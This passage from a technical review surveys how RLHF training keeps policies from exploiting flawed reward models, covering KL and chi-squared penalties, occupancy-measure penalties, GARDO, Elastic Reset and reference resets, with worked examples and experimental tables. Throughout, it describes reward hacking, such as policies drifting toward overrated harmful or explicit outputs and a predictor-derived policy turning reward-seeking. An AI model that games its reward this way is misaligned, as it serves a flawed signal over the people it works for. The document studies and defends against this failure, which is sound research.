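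Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran an adversarial search for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string was very improbable under Llama and its score was ordinary, so giving it a 1% share of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

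These tests are reassuring about one kind of failure in two reward models that are now old. They measured the reward, which could only suggest how the error is distributed, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Over-optimisation can also happen without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues think the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because error and value were dependent, so that whatever raised the error also tended to lower the true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

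### The chi-squared divergence

A different measure of distance reacts strongly to rare responses. The *chi-squared divergence*, written χ², is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1,

where the average again runs over the policy's responses. It averages the probability ratio itself, whereas the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm.

For the harmful response that goes from one in a million to 1%, χ² is about 100. A broad improvement, where the reference gives good and plain answers equally often and the policy gives good ones 90% of the time, has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats and a χ² of 0.64. A KL penalty is therefore more than four times as large for the improvement as for the harmful change, while a chi-squared penalty is about 150 times as large for the harmful change as for the improvement.

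Chi-squared also limits how much the reward model's average error can grow. If the error has standard deviation s across the reference's responses, moving to a policy π changes the average error by at most s · √χ². This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the change equals the average, over the reference's responses, of (π/π_ref − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) proves that no smaller bound holds in general. The harmful response attains the bound. If the reward model overrates that response by 100 points and is otherwise exact, s is 0.1 and √χ² is 10, so the average error can rise by at most 1 point. It does rise by 1 point, because the policy gives that response 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.082 nats, and converting it into a limit on the error would require an assumption about the error's tails.

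Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this into a training method. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the closed form so that β log z replaces the reward, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, and then fits the labellers' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, which amounts to applying a chi-squared penalty and a KL penalty together. They keep the KL penalty because the chi-squared penalty alone can give a response a probability of exactly zero, which breaks the rearrangement.

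The combined penalty sets a tighter limit on how much the optimum can raise the probability of any single response. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty alone lets a response become up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference, while the combined penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. For R/β = 10, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for χPO that DPO lacks. With n preference comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's true reward falls short of that of any policy π* by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is one plus π*'s chi-squared divergence from the reference. Only π* has to stay near the data, whereas DPO's error can depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent. The proof bounds the shortfall by the sum of two terms. The first is the penalty on π*, about βC, which reflects how training can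 keep the learned policy too close to the reference. The second comes from overestimating the learned policy's reward. This error grows with the square root of the policy's chi-squared divergence, while the penalty grows with the divergence itself, so the error can exceed the penalty by at most about ε²/β, where ε is the reward error on the reference's responses. Choosing β to balance the two terms gives the √(C/n) bound.

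In their four-response example, the reference gives a safe response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent response, with a reward of 1, and a bad one, with a reward of 0, with probability 1/(2n) each. The rest of the time it gives a worthless response. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learned reward may then rank the bad response above the excellent one. If it does, for n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, DPO's policy gives the bad response 69% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.16, below the reference's 0.25. χPO's policy gives the bad response at most 0.2% of the time. Neither method can identify the excellent response from such data, but χPO still learns to favour the safe one.

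The guarantee requires that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimal policy, and both conditions are hard to verify. The bound also contains a factor of e²ᴿ, which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so it describes how the error shrinks with more data but gives no usable figure for a real project.

Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the win rates against a baseline:

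| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting (β = 0.05, one training pass), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when the penalty is too weak or training runs too long. Part of this advantage may come from χPO keeping the policy closer to the reference model, because at the same β its policy had a much lower KL divergence than DPO's. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would have tested the shape of the penalty more directly.

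### Agents that act over many steps

A policy can also stay close to the reference in every action and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated controller that gives insulin to diabetic patients. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so training lowers the doses a little. Each dose is similar to one the reference controller might have given, but over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

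They therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Their theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ across the situations and actions of the reference policy. Measuring each gain over the reference in standard deviations of the reward concerned,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

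where χ² now compares the two occupancy measures. The bound follows from splitting the standardised proxy into ρ times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) to the proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy gain can be at most one standard deviation, and a policy that achieves it has a true gain of at least 0.5. With a correlation of 0.3, the guarantee drops to 0.15. A developer who can't observe the true reward has to estimate the correlation.

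Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings, with five training runs for each and the best strength chosen for each penalty. In the insulin task, the reference policy scored −72.6 on the true reward, and policies trained without a penalty scored −599. Policies trained with a KL penalty on actions scored −73.4, no better than the reference, while those trained with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy scored −47.6. Occupancy penalties also produced the best results in the traffic, pandemic and grid-world simulations.

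For a chatbot that writes one response to each prompt, the response counts as a single action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. That leaves the choice between KL and chi-squared, for which the evidence is weaker. With a larger reward model as the true reward, the starting model scored 16.37. Training raised the score to 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, but lowered it to 9.16 without a penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27. The case for occupancy penalties is stronger for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test those.

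Bakshi and Bose later got mixed results with robot planners that generate 256 possible plans around a policy copied from demonstrations, score them with a learned reward and execute a weighted average of them. The standard weights are proportional to exp(score/λ), the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty. Lowering λ, which gives high-scoring plans more weight, cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward models agreed with 75 to 97% of held-out labels. With a reward learned from 300 human labels, the planner with a lower λ never opened a drawer in 20 runs, while the copied policy opened it in all ten of its runs.

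Replacing the exponential weights with chi-squared ones helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Bakshi and Bose's safest method also used 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals to set the penalty's strength. It kept 86 to 94% of the copied policy's return on the two tasks where they report this figure. That limits the damage, but the robot would have done better on those tasks without any search. The method can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

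### Penalising only suspicious samples

Penalising every unusual response more strongly also suppresses the good ones. To avoid this, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) penalises only samples whose reward looks unreliable. The paper studies text-to-image models, where failures are easy to see. When the reward measures only whether software can read the words in an image, ordinary reinforcement learning produces legible signs in noisy, unrealistic pictures.

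GARDO compares the reward being optimised with two other reward models that are not part of the training objective. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image outscores under the optimised reward, then subtracts the average share it outscores under the other two. A large difference means that the optimised reward is suspiciously high. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples with the largest differences, and He et al. report that this is enough to prevent reward exploitation in their experiments.

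GARDO depends on the auxiliary models making different errors from the main one. If all three overrate an image, GARDO does not penalize it. The samples it does select still receive a KL penalty, which grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. The results also come from images, and reward models may agree more often on exploits in text.

### A reference that only predicts good behaviour

So far the reference has given harmful responses a low probability. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this is hard to ensure when the reference is a predictive model. Staying close in KL to a trusted person would rule out anything the person would never do, because any chance of doing it would make the divergence infinite. But the reference model only predicts what such a person would write, and a good predictor remains uncertain in situations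 unlike its training data.

The analysis treats the reference as an ideal Bayesian predictor, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. If one hypothesis has weight w, the predictor gives every sequence at least w times the probability that this hypothesis gives it. A policy that behaves exactly as the hypothesis predicts therefore has a KL divergence of at most log(1/w) from the reference, however long it runs. One such hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then follow a simple, reward-seeking rule. The training data contain no evidence against it, because the event has never happened. If describing this hypothesis takes 20 bits more than describing normal behaviour, it has about a millionth of the normal hypothesis's weight. A policy that follows it then has a total KL divergence of about 14 nats from the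 reference, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for that.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and regard the results as evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose a more cautious reference that gives an action substantial probability only if all the leading hypotheses do, and otherwise asks for help. The proposal is theoretical, and people would need to answer the requests.

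### Faults the reference already has

A KL penalty can also preserve bad behaviour that was common from the start, since responses with equal proxy rewards keep their original odds. If the reference model gives a wrong answer nine times as often as a right one and the reward model scores them equally, the optimal policy will also give the wrong answer nine times as often. Reversing those odds requires the right answer's reward to be higher by β · log 81, or about 4.4β. He and colleagues describe a similar problem in image models, where a good sample stays rare after training because it was rare before.

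The penalty also does not protect against a reward that favours the wrong outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an accident of this kind. While the researchers were training GPT-2 to continue texts in a positive tone, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. The account is brief, but since the text stayed fluent, the two reversals must have left the penalty pulling towards the reference. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The fluent text did not reveal the error, because the reference could write explicit text as fluently as anything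 else.

The same conservatism is useful when the reference is safe and the new training data are harmful. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér et al., 2025) studied models that become harmful in many areas after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. One defence it tested, a KL penalty towards the original, safe model during fine-tuning, reduced the spread of harmful behaviour to other areas. But the penalty also hindered learning on harmless tasks whose correct answers were far from what the safe model would have written.

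## Elastic Reset: returning the policy to an average of its past

A KL penalty limits drift by changing what training maximises. A developer can also leave the objective unchanged, let the policy drift for a while and then move its weights back. The simplest version restores the starting weights, which loses all the reward gained since. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead resets the policy to a running average of its past weights.

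### The algorithm

The method keeps three sets of weights. One is the policy θ, one is its exponential moving average (EMA) θ̄, and one is the initial model θ₀, which never changes. All three start out equal. The developer chooses a decay m, slightly below 1, and a reset interval n. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Update the policy θ with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Update the average: θ̄ ← m · θ̄ + (1 − m) · θ.
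3. After every n updates, set the policy to the average (θ ← θ̄), then set the average to the initial model (θ̄ ← θ₀).

The resets don't change PPO's value function, a network that predicts how much reward a partly written response will end up with. PPO makes a token more likely if it leads to more reward than predicted. After a reset, the policy therefore still benefits from what the value function learned about promising openings. The predictions will be somewhat off at first, because they describe the policy from before the reset.

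Elastic Reset needs memory for two extra copies of the weights. Unlike the reference model in a KL penalty, these copies don't process any text, so they can be kept in cheaper memory between updates. A developer can also combine resets with a KL penalty, since resets change the weights and the penalty changes the objective.

A single-weight example shows what each reset contributes. Suppose the weight starts at 0, every update raises it by 1, m is 0.9 and resets come every ten updates. After ten updates the policy is at 10 and its average is at 4.1. Elastic Reset moves the policy to 4.1 and the average to 0, then training continues. The table gives the policy's position just after each reset for Elastic Reset and for two simpler methods, each of which uses only one of these two kinds of reset.

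| | Elastic Reset | Policy to average, average never reset | Policy to initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reset 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| After reset 2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0 |
| After reset 3 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 0 |
| After reset 10 | 11.7 | 41.4 | 0 |

If the average is never reset, the policy keeps 4.1 of every ten units it moves and drifts without limit, though more slowly than in ordinary training. Resetting the average to the initial model brings the starting weights back into every cycle, so the policy's position after a reset levels off at 11.9. In general, it levels off at g/mⁿ, where g is its position after the first reset. Real weights do not move at a steady speed in a straight line, but the two resets play the same roles.

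Noukhovitch and colleagues compared the same three methods in training runs. Even the two that reset only the policy worked fairly well. Resetting it to an average that was never itself reset gave more reward, while resetting it to the initial model gave less drift. Elastic Reset did better than either.

### Iterated learning and earlier resets

The idea of repeatedly resetting a model comes partly from research on how languages evolve. In *iterated learning*, each generation of speakers learns a language from a limited sample of what the previous generation said. Features that are hard to learn from a small sample tend to disappear, and simulations of this process can produce regular, structured languages that nobody designed.

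Lu and colleagues adapted this to language drift in 2020 and called it *seeded iterated learning*. The student is a model that has already learned from human text. A copy of it, the teacher, trains on the task for a fixed number of steps and drifts. The teacher then generates a set of outputs, and the student, which has not trained on the task itself, learns to imitate them for a limited time. The next teacher is a copy of the updated student. Brief imitation is meant to pass on the useful skills while losing much of the drift, since the student starts from weights that still produce good language.

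Elastic Reset uses the same cycle of training and partial return, but replaces the student with an average of weights. This avoids generating a dataset and training on it. It also removes the step in which a learner might pick up some habits more easily than others. The theory of iterated learning does not establish whether averaging filters out drift in a comparable way, so that has to be tested by experiment.

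Resets have a separate history in reinforcement learning, where they were used to help agents keep learning. Nikishin and colleagues found in 2022 that agents can overfit to their earliest experience and then learn poorly from later data. They periodically reset part or all of an agent's network to random weights but kept its stored experience, so that the agent could relearn quickly. RLHF with PPO has no such store, since each update uses responses that the policy has just written. A language model also can't go back to random weights without losing its language, so Elastic Reset moves the policy back towards the initial model, while the value function retains some of what it learned during training.

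A gentler form of reset applies a small pull at every update. *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, from 2024, models the weights with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random movement with a constant pull towards a centre. Leaving out the noise, the pull replaces θ with

γ · θ + (1 − γ) · μ₀,

where μ₀ is the centre of the distribution that supplied the initial weights. A γ of 1 leaves the weights alone and a γ of 0 resets them completely. The method estimates γ from the data, so it resets harder when old weights fit new data badly. It performed well in supervised learning on changing data and in reinforcement learning from stored experience. Both are tests of how well a network adapts, and the method would need a different signal to detect that a language model is adapting too well to a flawed reward.

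### How far back a reset goes

How much of the starting model survives in the average depends on the decay and on the number of times the average has moved since the last reset. After k updates of the average,

θ̄ = mᵏ · θ₀ + (1 − m) · (θₖ + m · θₖ₋₁ + … + mᵏ⁻¹ · θ₁),

so the initial model's share is mᵏ. Noukhovitch and colleagues used a decay of 0.995. At that rate the initial model's share halves every 138 updates, and it is below 1% after 1,000. Yet they describe the resets as tens of thousands of updates apart. If the average moved at every one of those updates, the initial model would have vanished from it long before each reset, and setting the average back to the initial model would be pointless.

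The film-review experiment helps to explain the large numbers. Its set-up comes from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022), where training ran for 64,000 steps and updated the networks once every 1,280 steps. In the accompanying code library, Allen AI's *RL4LMs*, a step is one generated token. At 48 tokens per completed review, 1,280 steps produce about 27 reviews, and the whole run produces about 1,300.

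PPO makes five passes over each batch of 1,280 tokens in groups of 64, which gives 100 gradient steps per batch. The run has 50 rounds, or 5,000 gradient steps in total. Elastic Reset's resets came about 17 rounds apart, which is almost 22,000 tokens but only about 1,700 gradient steps.

How far back a reset takes the policy then depends on whether the average updates after every gradient step or once per round. The table gives the initial model's share of the average after different numbers of updates. The last column gives the average's position on the path from the initial model (0%) to the current policy (100%), assuming the weights moved from one to the other in a straight line at a steady rate.

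| Updates of the average before a reset | In the film-review run, this means updating | Initial model's share | Position on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | once per round | 92% | 4% |
| 85 | once per pass over a batch | 65% | 19% |
| 1,700 | at every gradient step | 0.02% | 88% |
| 22,000 | once per token | practically 0 | 99% |

Resetting to an average that is updated at every gradient step takes the policy back by only an eighth of the distance it has covered, while resetting to one that is updated once per round takes it nearly all the way back to the initial model. In the second case, the policy has to relearn the task with the help of the value function.

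The second reading fits the reported behaviour better. Noukhovitch and colleagues say that the policy "recovers quickly after resets", which implies that a reset noticeably lowers its reward. In the translation game, Elastic Reset also restored the intermediate English to its original quality, which undoing an eighth of the movement would probably not achieve. Averaging might itself repair some drift by cancelling changes that point in different directions from one update to the next. But the simpler explanation for the lower drift is that the policy repeatedly returns close to its starting point and never has time to move far away.

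That explanation makes it harder to say why Elastic Reset did better than its simpler variants. The film-review schedule allows only two resets. If the average moves once per round, the second reset leaves the policy less than one round of training away from the initial model. That distance would be about one and a half rounds if the average were never reset, and zero if the policy returned to the initial model itself. Differences that small should hardly matter after another 16 rounds of training. If the average moves at every gradient step, the initial model makes up only 0.02% of it, so Elastic Reset is practically identical to the version that never resets the average. The three methods would differ clearly only at some rate in between, such as once per pass. Otherwise, chance differences between runs could account for much of the ranking.

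### Three experiments

Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that final scores are not enough to compare methods, because one method may gain more reward only by drifting further. They therefore compare how much reward each method gets for a given amount of drift. This matters especially for resets, since reward and drift both fall at a reset and then climb again. A run that stops just after a reset will show less reward and less drift than one that stops just before the next reset.

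**Translation.** This is the translation game described earlier, in which training scores only the final German. Both models had first learned from ordinary translations.

| | German BLEU (the task) | English BLEU (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| French–English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Training without an anchor | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty kept the whole 2.4-point gain in German but prevented only 1.2 of the 6.7 points lost in English. Elastic Reset prevented the entire loss and kept 2.1 points of the gain. The difference in English is far too large to be due to the random seed. The KL result depends on β, and a stronger penalty would have protected more English but reduced the gain in German, so the important comparison is the one at equal drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that Elastic Reset also outperformed earlier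 methods on this benchmark.

Elastic Reset's result also shows that, in this game, most of the gain in German did not require bad English, so the drift in ordinary training was largely a side effect. Resetting the policy can therefore lead to nearly the same reward with less drift. Where a higher reward does require the unwanted behaviour, resetting would only delay it.

In the film review task, GPT-2 receives up to 64 tokens of a review and writes the next 48, and a classifier scores how positive the text is. The dataset has 25,000 reviews for training and 5,000 for testing. Ramamurthy and colleagues tried several versions of PPO with a KL penalty that adjusts to keep the policy near a target divergence, and one version with no limit on divergence.

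| | Sentiment score | Perplexity on real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.489 | 32.45 |
| PPO | 0.596 | 33.45 |
| Elastic Reset | 0.611 | 33.32 |

Elastic Reset did better on both measures, by 0.015 in sentiment and 0.13 in perplexity, but both differences are within the reported spread between runs. The abstract's claim that the method "outperforms all baselines" here is true of the averages but suggests more than the data support. PPO itself drifted very little, so a reset had little drift to remove. The small scale may be part of the reason, since a policy that generates only 1,300 short texts during training has few opportunities to drift.

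**Technical questions.** The largest experiment used StackLLaMA, a chatbot that Hugging Face built from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. It answers questions like those on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and its reward model was trained on users' votes on real answers. Many of the questions are about programming, but the reward model scores the text of an answer without running any code in it. To measure the alignment tax, Noukhovitch and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests. The pass@1 score is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt.

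| | Gain in reward | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 11.0% |
| PPO | 0.81 | 7.8% |
| Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 11.0% |

Ordinary PPO lowered the model's programming score by more than a quarter, while Elastic Reset preserved the score and gained more reward. This is the most relevant of the three results for a developer, because the model is a working chatbot whose users would care about losing that ability. It is less certain than the translation result because the benchmark has only 164 problems. The difference of 3.2 percentage points amounts to about five problems, and a single score near 11% has a sampling error of about 2.4 points. Testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison more precise than that figure suggests, but a second benchmark would have helped. The model also had little programming ability to lose, since it solved only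 one problem in nine, and the same training might affect a better model more or less.

### Drift without a gold reward

None of these experiments compared the proxy reward with a gold reward or with human judgement, a limitation that Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge. The results are evidence that resets reduce the loss of fluency and other abilities, but they do not establish whether resets reduce exploitation of the reward model. StackLLaMA's extra reward under Elastic Reset could equally come from better answers or from answers that the reward model overrates, since the same reward model supplied the training signal and the final score. Perplexity and HumanEval would not distinguish between these explanations.

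Resets may give limited protection against exploits of the reward model. A reset returns the policy to a region where exploits are rarer, and the policy may never learn an exploit that takes longer than one interval to learn. But the reset does not change the reward model, so training pushes the policy towards the same exploits again. The value function, which is not reset, may even speed this up, because it has learned to predict a high reward for the response openings that led to them. Correcting the reward would require new labels, and some later methods restart the policy from the SFT model after collecting them.

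The other difficulty that Noukhovitch and colleagues point out is that the results are sensitive to the reset interval. If resets are too close together, the policy has no time to regain its reward, and if they are too far apart, it drifts almost as much as it would without them. A single late reset might come after the policy has already drifted too far. The right interval depends on how fast the policy learns and drifts, which varies with the task, learning rate and batch size, so a developer has to find it by trial, much as with β. Resetting whenever a measure of drift passes a limit would avoid fixing the interval in advance, but only for kinds of drift that somebody has thought to measure.

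The 7-billion-parameter chatbot seems to be the largest model on which anyone has published results for Elastic Reset, although the code for the original experiments is public. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method in its related work, alongside methods that move the reference model forward and leave the policy where it is.

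## Moving the reference model forward during training

Elastic Reset moves the policy back towards its starting point. A developer can instead move the reference model towards the policy, so that the KL penalty measures the distance from a recent version of the policy rather than from the SFT model. In a *reference reset*, the developer copies the policy's weights into the reference, either at fixed intervals or when progress stalls. The reference can also be a running average of the policy's weights, which follows the policy with a delay.

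### Resets in long training runs

Developers adopted reference resets because a fixed reference seemed to stop long runs from improving. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since expanded, credits the idea to ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning; Liu et al., 2025). The survey explains that training on checkable tasks stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence outweighs the reward.

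In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from Nvidia, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe the same technique. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. They kept a very weak penalty, β = 0.0001, because it helped the model's outputs stay varied. Training took eight successive runs, and they reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped rising. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, the record of past gradients that shapes each update.

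The clearest evidence comes from the first two runs. When Liu, Diao and colleagues extended the first run, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. When they instead reset the reference and the optimiser and continued with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. This comparison can't separate the effects of the two resets. Several later stages also used new data, a changed reward or more samples per prompt, so the final model's gains are weak evidence of what resets do.

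With β this small, it also seems incomplete to say that the penalty outweighs the reward. GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty pushes on a token in proportion to how much rarer it has become than under the reference. The reward's push has a weight of around 1, so at this β the penalty matches it only for tokens that have become about 10,000 times rarer. A few such tokens can disrupt training, but that is a narrower problem than the model's accumulated distance from the reference.

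The third run ended when the model began repeating its answers without stopping. The penalty had not prevented this, so the developers changed the reward to give lower scores to responses without a proper ending.

### Why the total distance has no limit

The closed form for the optimal policy shows what repeated resets do. Write π₀ for the original reference and suppose that every round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. Then

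π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β),

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β),

and after k rounds

πₖ ∝ π₀ · exp(k r/β) = π₀ · exp(r / (β/k)).

So k rounds with penalty β have the same optimum as a single round with penalty β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.3 are equivalent to one at β = 0.03, and with enough rounds the penalty for moving away from the original model practically disappears.

The earlier example shows how misleading the KL divergence can become. It has three responses, one of which is a rare exploit that the reward model badly overrates. The table follows four rounds at β = 2, with a reference reset after each.

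| Round | Share of exploits | Average true value | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8.9% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 46.9% | −0.12 | 0.51 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 88.3% | −0.79 | 0.38 | 5.79 |

A developer who monitored only the distance from the current reference would never see it exceed about half a nat, even though the policy would end up exactly where a single round at β = 0.5 would have taken it.

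A reset can also make a fault harder to remove. Suppose the developer resets the reference after round 4, then discovers the exploit and corrects the exploit's reward to its true value of −1. At β = 2, the next round multiplies the odds of a good answer relative to the exploit by e. The exploit would still be almost four times as likely as the good answer, because the penalty now keeps the model close to a reference that favours the exploit. With the original model as the reference, the good answer would be about 800 times as likely as the exploit.

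### An anchor that follows the policy

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the reference model with an exponential moving average (with decay m) of the policy's weights, like the one Elastic Reset keeps. This takes no additional memory, because a KL penalty already needs a stored reference.

Their analysis of the gap between policy and average makes the difference from a fixed anchor precise. Consider one direction in which the reward pushes the policy's weights by a constant amount g per update, while the penalty pulls them back by a share c of their distance from the reference. With a fixed reference, the policy stops at a distance of g/c, where the push and the pull are equal. With a moving average, the gap instead settles at

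g / (1 − m + c).

The reference closes a share 1 − m of this gap at each update, so the policy continues to move at a speed of

g · (1 − m) / (1 − m + c).

With m = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the policy moves at half its unpenalized speed for as long as the push lasts, whereas a fixed reference would stop it at a distance of 100g. A moving reference therefore limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far. The calculation assumes small, steady changes, and real gradients vary, but this contrast doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

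Zhang and Ba tested their method on tasks with checkable answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 50.8% after ordinary GRPO and 53.9% with their method. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. Zhang and Ba credit the moving anchor for these gains in their experimental section, but in the abstract they credit it together with a new way of estimating the KL divergence. The model also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that it did not gain accuracy by giving up variety.

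The contributions are easier to separate in a second experiment, where a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. Ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2% over seven datasets, and the moving anchor alone raised this to 34.8%. Adding the new estimate and reversing the direction of the divergence, so that it averages over the reference's probabilities, raised it to 42.3%. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from how Zhang and Ba calculated the penalty. Their estimate calculates the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens and samples the rest, which gives the policy more information at each step.

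### Moving the reference in DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied the technique to preference training, using both hard resets and running averages to update the reference model in DPO. DPO is supposed to raise the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, but in practice it often lowers both, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared. The loss also becomes flatter as training separates the pairs, which Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect makes this process hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference model restores the slope.

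To measure over-optimisation, they had GPT-4 rate a 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers to 150 provocative prompts. The ordinary and modified methods did about equally well when the trained models were close to the SFT model. Further from it, the models with a moving reference scored higher at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and their scores peaked later. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that a fixed penalty did not improve the best gold reward at a given distance. The moving-reference models also scored higher at the same level of diversity.

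The β/k formula matches one result of this experiment. Training took about 1,256 updates, so resets every 512 updates divided it into three rounds. The modified method at β = 0.03 reached the same distance from the SFT model as ordinary DPO at β = 0.01, as the formula predicts for three rounds. This may be a coincidence, because each round may not have reached its optimum.

The interval between resets matters a great deal. In direct comparisons with ordinary DPO, the model with resets every 512 updates won 41.8%, lost 34.2% and tied the rest. With resets every 64 updates, it won 29.6% and lost 51.0%. Yet on other data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did well with resets every 32 updates. Its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 27.7%, compared with 18.2% for ordinary DPO, although Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from another paper. GPT-4 made all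 these judgements, and the researchers acknowledge doubts about relying on it.

### Reference resets against a gold reward

Neither the Nvidia experiments nor those of Zhang and Ba used a learned reward model, so they could not show whether a moving reference reduces exploitation of such a model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this. Noukhovitch, who had proposed Elastic Reset, wrote it with Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, whose earlier work compared reward models for the starting and current policies. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold reward. They reset the reference every 200 gradient steps and tuned β separately for each method. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

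| | SFT model | DPO | DPO with reference resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the models and made no real difference for the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets did better than the larger one with a fixed reference. DPO gained little from resets, in contrast to the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues.

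Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried smaller fixed values of β, from 0.03 to 0.08, on Pythia 1B, and none matched the resets. They also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed β of 0.06, which should have about the same optimum as five rounds of resets. By step 1,200 the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

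Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested whether the penalty needs to be strong early and weak later. They kept the original reference and lowered β to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds, which gives each round the same optimum as resets would. This worked better than any constant β but not as well as resets. They suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, which a falling β doesn't do.

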